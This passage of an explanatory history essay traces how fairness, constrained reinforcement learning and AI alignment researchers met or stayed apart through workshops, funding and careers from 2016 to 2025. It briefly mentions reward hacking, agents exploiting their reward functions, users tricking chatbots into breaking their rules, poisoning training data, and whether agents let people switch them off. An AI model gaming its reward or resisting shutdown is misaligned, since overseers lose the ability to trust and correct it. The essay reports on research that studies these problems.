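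The organisers repeated the workshop that December at NIPS in Barcelona, with some changes to the team. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, co-sponsored it and counted 29 papers. NIPS (2016) lists talks on subjects such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), software bugs and aircraft collision avoidance. None of the titles mentions fairness or constrained reinforcement learning, but Yishay Mansour's talk was close to the mathematics of constrained learning. He described learning as a game between a predictor and an adversary that corrupts the predictor's inputs, and solved the game using an ordinary learning algorithm. Agarwal's fairness method has a similar structure, but replaces the adversary with a player who raises multipliers.

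Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, picked out three of the workshop's papers in her review of the conference, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016). Two concerned how an agent learns its reward and whether it lets people switch it off, and the third, by Zachary Lipton and others, was closer to safe reinforcement learning. Krakovna explains that an agent that has learned to avoid disasters stops experiencing them, so it may forget about them and repeat its old mistakes. Lipton and his colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict how likely each state was to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps. Achiam and colleagues used a similar prediction in 2017 to give CPO an extra safety margin. Krakovna noted that most of the safety papers at the conference were about inferring rewards from behaviour, and she hoped for more variety the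 following year.

In *CfP*, the organisers' call for the December workshop, Steinhardt (2016) asked how a system could learn a value function that "captures and balances all relevant considerations". Balancing everything in one function is also closer to RLHF's single reward than to a separate cost with a limit.

The workshop's third meeting was in Sydney on 11 August 2017. Its call for papers, sent out by ICML (2017), added reward hacking and how people adapt to a system once it is in use. The organisers wanted to bring together people from reinforcement learning, human-robot interaction, game theory, cognitive science and security, but did not mention fairness. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO at the same conference. However, ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists a general reinforcement learning workshop on the same day, so anyone interested in CPO had to choose between the two workshops.

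Timetables also separated researchers working on closely related statistical questions. Aaron Roth, who works on fairness and privacy, helped organise a different workshop on the same day as each of the 2016 meetings. The June workshop, on differential privacy, was in another room of the same hotel, according to ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016). The December workshop was on adaptive data analysis, which studies how conclusions can remain valid when people reuse data. Seldonian algorithms avoid this problem by testing only one candidate on the held-out data.

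Two of the organisers connected the groups through their research. Percy Liang helped run both 2016 workshops and later co-wrote Hashimoto's and Sagawa's papers on training for the worst-served group. Adrian Weller helped run all three workshops and in 2017 co-wrote a paper on fair classification with Zafar and Isabel Valera. These links don't prove that a particular idea passed from one group to another. But they make it less surprising that worst-group training reached alignment research while limits on error rates mostly did not, since Liang, who helped develop worst-group training, already had contact with alignment researchers.

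### One day in New Orleans

The SafeML workshop, at the ICLR conference on 6 May 2019, mixed the groups more deliberately. One of its main goals, according to Krakovna (2019), *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Its eight organisers included Weller, Krakovna and Silvia Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher who worked on causal definitions of fairness. Another organiser, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, later co-wrote Kwa and colleagues' analysis of when the KL penalty fails.

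The call for papers for ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019) divided safety into specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). It listed fairness under specification, alongside reward hacking and side effects. Under robustness, it listed safe exploration and whether designers can bound the probability of catastrophic failure, which is essentially the question Seldonian algorithms address.

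The table shows which of three topics the organisers named in each programme or call for papers.

| Meeting | Fairness | Learning people's values | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAT/ML, December 2014 | yes | no | no |
| MIRI colloquium, May–June 2016 | no | yes | no |
| Reliable ML, June 2016 | no | no | no |
| Reliable ML, December 2016 | no | yes | no |
| Reliable ML, August 2017 | no | yes | no |
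| SafeML, May 2019 | yes | yes | yes |

Inviting everyone did not produce an even mix. Krakovna counted 35 accepted papers:

- 14 on adversarial examples;
- 5 on interpretability;
- 5 on long-term safety or value alignment;
- 3 on safe reinforcement learning;
- 3 on other kinds of robustness;
- 2 on fairness;
- 2 on verification;
- 1 on privacy.

Adversarial examples dominated because half of the near-term submissions were about them, so the imbalance reflects what researchers submitted more than what the organisers wanted. About 100 people attended, less than a quarter of the number expected at the first FAT* conference.

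Several papers on long-term safety dealt with problems that researchers on constrained learning would have recognised. Ryan Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard tasks, including Mountain Car, which Thomas and colleagues had used in 2015. In each task, the observed reward differed from the true one, so the agent could score well by doing the wrong thing. The quantilizer earned more true reward than either ordinary reinforcement learning or straightforward imitation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise and block catastrophic actions, which reduced catastrophes in new environments but also lowered performance somewhat. Vanessa Kosoy proposed an agent that hands some decisions to an outside adviser to avoid traps it could not recover from.

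Panellists discussing what the different areas had in common thought that work on adversarial examples could help with value alignment, because an agent that exploits its reward function has in effect found an adversarial example for it. They also warned that near-term and long-term problems may look alike but need different solutions. That warning applies to constraints too, since harmful answers are harder to count than collisions. Another panel wanted more input from social scientists on formal definitions of fairness, and FAT* organisers arranged roughly that at their own conference the following year.

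### After 2019

In December 2019, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Yinlam Chow and three others ran a NeurIPS workshop on safety and robustness in decision-making, which gave researchers on constrained reinforcement learning a meeting of their own. Later workshops on constrained optimisation have given people who work on Lagrange multipliers another place to meet.

Krakovna and Steinhardt helped organise a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety in 2022. Its main headings were robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, so fairness again had no separate heading. Language models then became a common subject of study for the groups. In 2023, David Krueger, who had presented a paper at SafeML, helped start a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling, which invited work on both bias and safety. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart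 Russell, included both subjects in its name and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

The groups were therefore most separate between about 2020 and 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic developed their first RLHF chatbots. By the time the groups were meeting again, companies already had working methods. That timing may have mattered, but OpenAI's researchers knew about constrained reinforcement learning anyway, so more meetings might not have changed their choice of method.

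The 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* covers shifting distributions, chatbots that users trick into breaking their rules, and people who game algorithms. These topics overlap heavily with the questions of 2016, but the overlap and the similar title don't show that the workshop continues the earlier series.

### Separate sources of money

Funders were mostly divided in the same way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, sponsored the December 2016 workshop together with CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. FAT* had entirely different sponsors in 2018, including the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research.

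Workshops cost little compared with research. Open Philanthropy gave $6,771 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. According to its records, it later gave $3,000 for an ICLR workshop meant to bring experts in those two subjects together with AI safety researchers. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) lists $12,545 for a meeting between machine learning researchers and policy experts. Open Philanthropy classed all three grants under potential risks from advanced AI. A similar sum could have paid for a workshop on fairness and alignment, so lack of money is a poor explanation for how rarely the two groups met.

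The Seldonian work had other supporters. *Authors of Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, a web page by Philip Thomas from around the end of 2019, lists Adobe, through gifts, and the US Army Research Office as current funders. Adobe's interest went back to the start, since Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh worked there when they developed safe policy improvement with Thomas. The US National Science Foundation probably supported at least part of the work too, because its public repository of papers from research it has funded includes the *Science* paper by Thomas and colleagues.

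NSF also funded research in both fields through separate programmes. In 2019 it joined Amazon in a programme on fairness in AI, to which each promised up to $10 million over three years. In 2023 it joined Open Philanthropy in a programme on safe learning-enabled systems, worth about $20 million. The goal of the second programme was systems whose safety people could ensure with high confidence, which is very close to the goal of Seldonian algorithms. A researcher with a method for limiting any user-defined harm could reasonably have applied to either programme, but would have had to present it as a fairness method to the first and a safety method to the second.

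Fairness and alignment researchers were already holding separate meetings in 2016, before either of the joint NSF programmes existed. The funding categories may have reinforced the division between the two groups, but they cannot have started it.

### People who moved without their methods

The careers below show how a researcher could carry a method from one field to the other, but not how often this happened, because the people who come to mind are the ones who moved. Suppose that 200 people published on constrained learning and ten of them later worked on aligning language models. Someone who looks for familiar names on famous alignment papers will find only those ten, and will conclude that everyone moved when 95% stayed.

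Joshua Achiam's career is the best-known link between the groups. Achiam's *About Me* describes a doctorate at Berkeley, finished in 2021, and research at OpenAI that was mostly about safe exploration. Achiam then became OpenAI's head of mission alignment and, in February 2026, its chief futurist. Achiam brought constrained reinforcement learning to OpenAI in the form of Safety Gym, but the method did not carry over into the company's published work on chatbots, not even into the rule-based rewards that Achiam helped to develop. Achiam remained interested in safety throughout, but the later jobs were less about algorithms.

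Dario Amodei also worked on Safety Gym, then left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's early chatbots learned from a single reward model, and the "hard constraints" in its 2026 constitution are written prohibitions, so the word "constraints" is not evidence that Amodei brought the mathematics of constrained learning to the company.

Alex Beutel worked on fair classification at Google before moving to OpenAI, where Beutel co-wrote the papers on rule-based rewards and safe-completions. Neither method limits differences between groups. At Google, Beutel had reduced such differences with a penalty on the correlation between a classifier's scores and people's group, so Beutel may not have had a strict constraint to bring to OpenAI. Some of the interest in fairness did carry over. In 2024, Beutel and others at OpenAI studied how ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name, which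 can suggest a gender or ethnicity. They measured the differences but did not add a limit on them to training.

Constrained reinforcement learning reached chatbots mainly through Safe RLHF, which took its objective from Yinlam Chow's work, although Chow was not a co-author. Chow worked at Google and went on to study language models there, including how to train a model when only the best of its several answers will be used. That work does not depend on cost limits, so tracing Chow's career would not reveal the link to Safe RLHF.

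Unlike most company researchers, Tengyu Xu worked on safe reinforcement learning before leading the work on CGPO, Meta's constrained method. But CGPO does not use the Lagrange multiplier common in safe reinforcement learning.

### People who took the method to a new problem

The new methods that most closely match the old ones come from university groups that applied their existing tools to a new problem. Philip Thomas and Scott Niekum both did their doctorates under Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and later returned there as professors. They worked on human feedback without joining an AI company, and their 2025 method applies Thomas's original safety test to Niekum's specialty, learning from people.

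Blossom Metevier made the same transition while a student in the group. In 2019, Metevier led a paper on a Seldonian *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses one action at a time based on information about the situation. It could predict who would repay a loan or adjust an online tutorial while avoiding unfair treatment. In 2025, Metevier co-wrote HC-RLHF, which brought the method from fairness to alignment almost unchanged by applying the same kind of test to a chatbot's harmfulness.

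Yaodong Yang's group in Beijing followed a similar path from constrained reinforcement learning into alignment. In 2021, two years before he and his group released Safe RLHF, Yang co-wrote a version of CPO for several agents that act together. This strengthens the case that the group adopted Safe RLHF's method from earlier work rather than rediscovering it.

Aaron Roth remained a professor at the University of Pennsylvania while also doing research with Amazon. His work on multicalibration for language models used an idea from fairness research to correct a model's confidence. As with Thomas and Yang, the method moved mainly because its developer found a new use for it, rather than because he changed jobs.

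### People who stayed with their original problems

A fairer sample starts with a list made before the outcome was known, such as a paper's author list. CPO had four authors. Achiam went into alignment, whereas David Held and Aviv Tamar became professors working on robotics and reinforcement learning, and Pieter Abbeel co-founded a robotics company. For most of them, a robot that avoids collisions was the goal itself rather than a step toward something else.

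The web page on which Thomas listed the Seldonian authors offers another such sample, because it also names six students who were working on these algorithms at the time. Metevier is the only one of the six who co-wrote either of the group's 2025 papers on human feedback. The others were pursuing weaknesses and extensions of the original method:

- Stephen Giguere worked on guarantees that survive a change in the mix of people;
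- Yash Chandak worked on environments that change over time;
- Pinar Ozisik studied attacks on the training data;
- James Kostas wanted guarantees that carry over from one problem to a similar one;
- Sarah Brockman tested a fair algorithm on online tutorials.

Some of this work matters for language models, though the students did not set out to study them. Ozisik showed that maliciously changing part of the data can make a Seldonian algorithm badly violate its guarantee, and accidental corruption can do the same. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings from the public would have to worry about both. Thomas was also working with Shannon Roberts on warning systems for partly automated cars, in a study with human drivers.

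Research on safe policy improvement has also continued. In October 2025, *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extended the theory from stored data and small tables of states to agents that learn as they act and build a model of their surroundings. It proved that restricting each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy ensures steady improvement. All three researchers work at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and two also list Cohere, a company that develops language models, but their paper is still about the original problem of changing a policy without making it worse.
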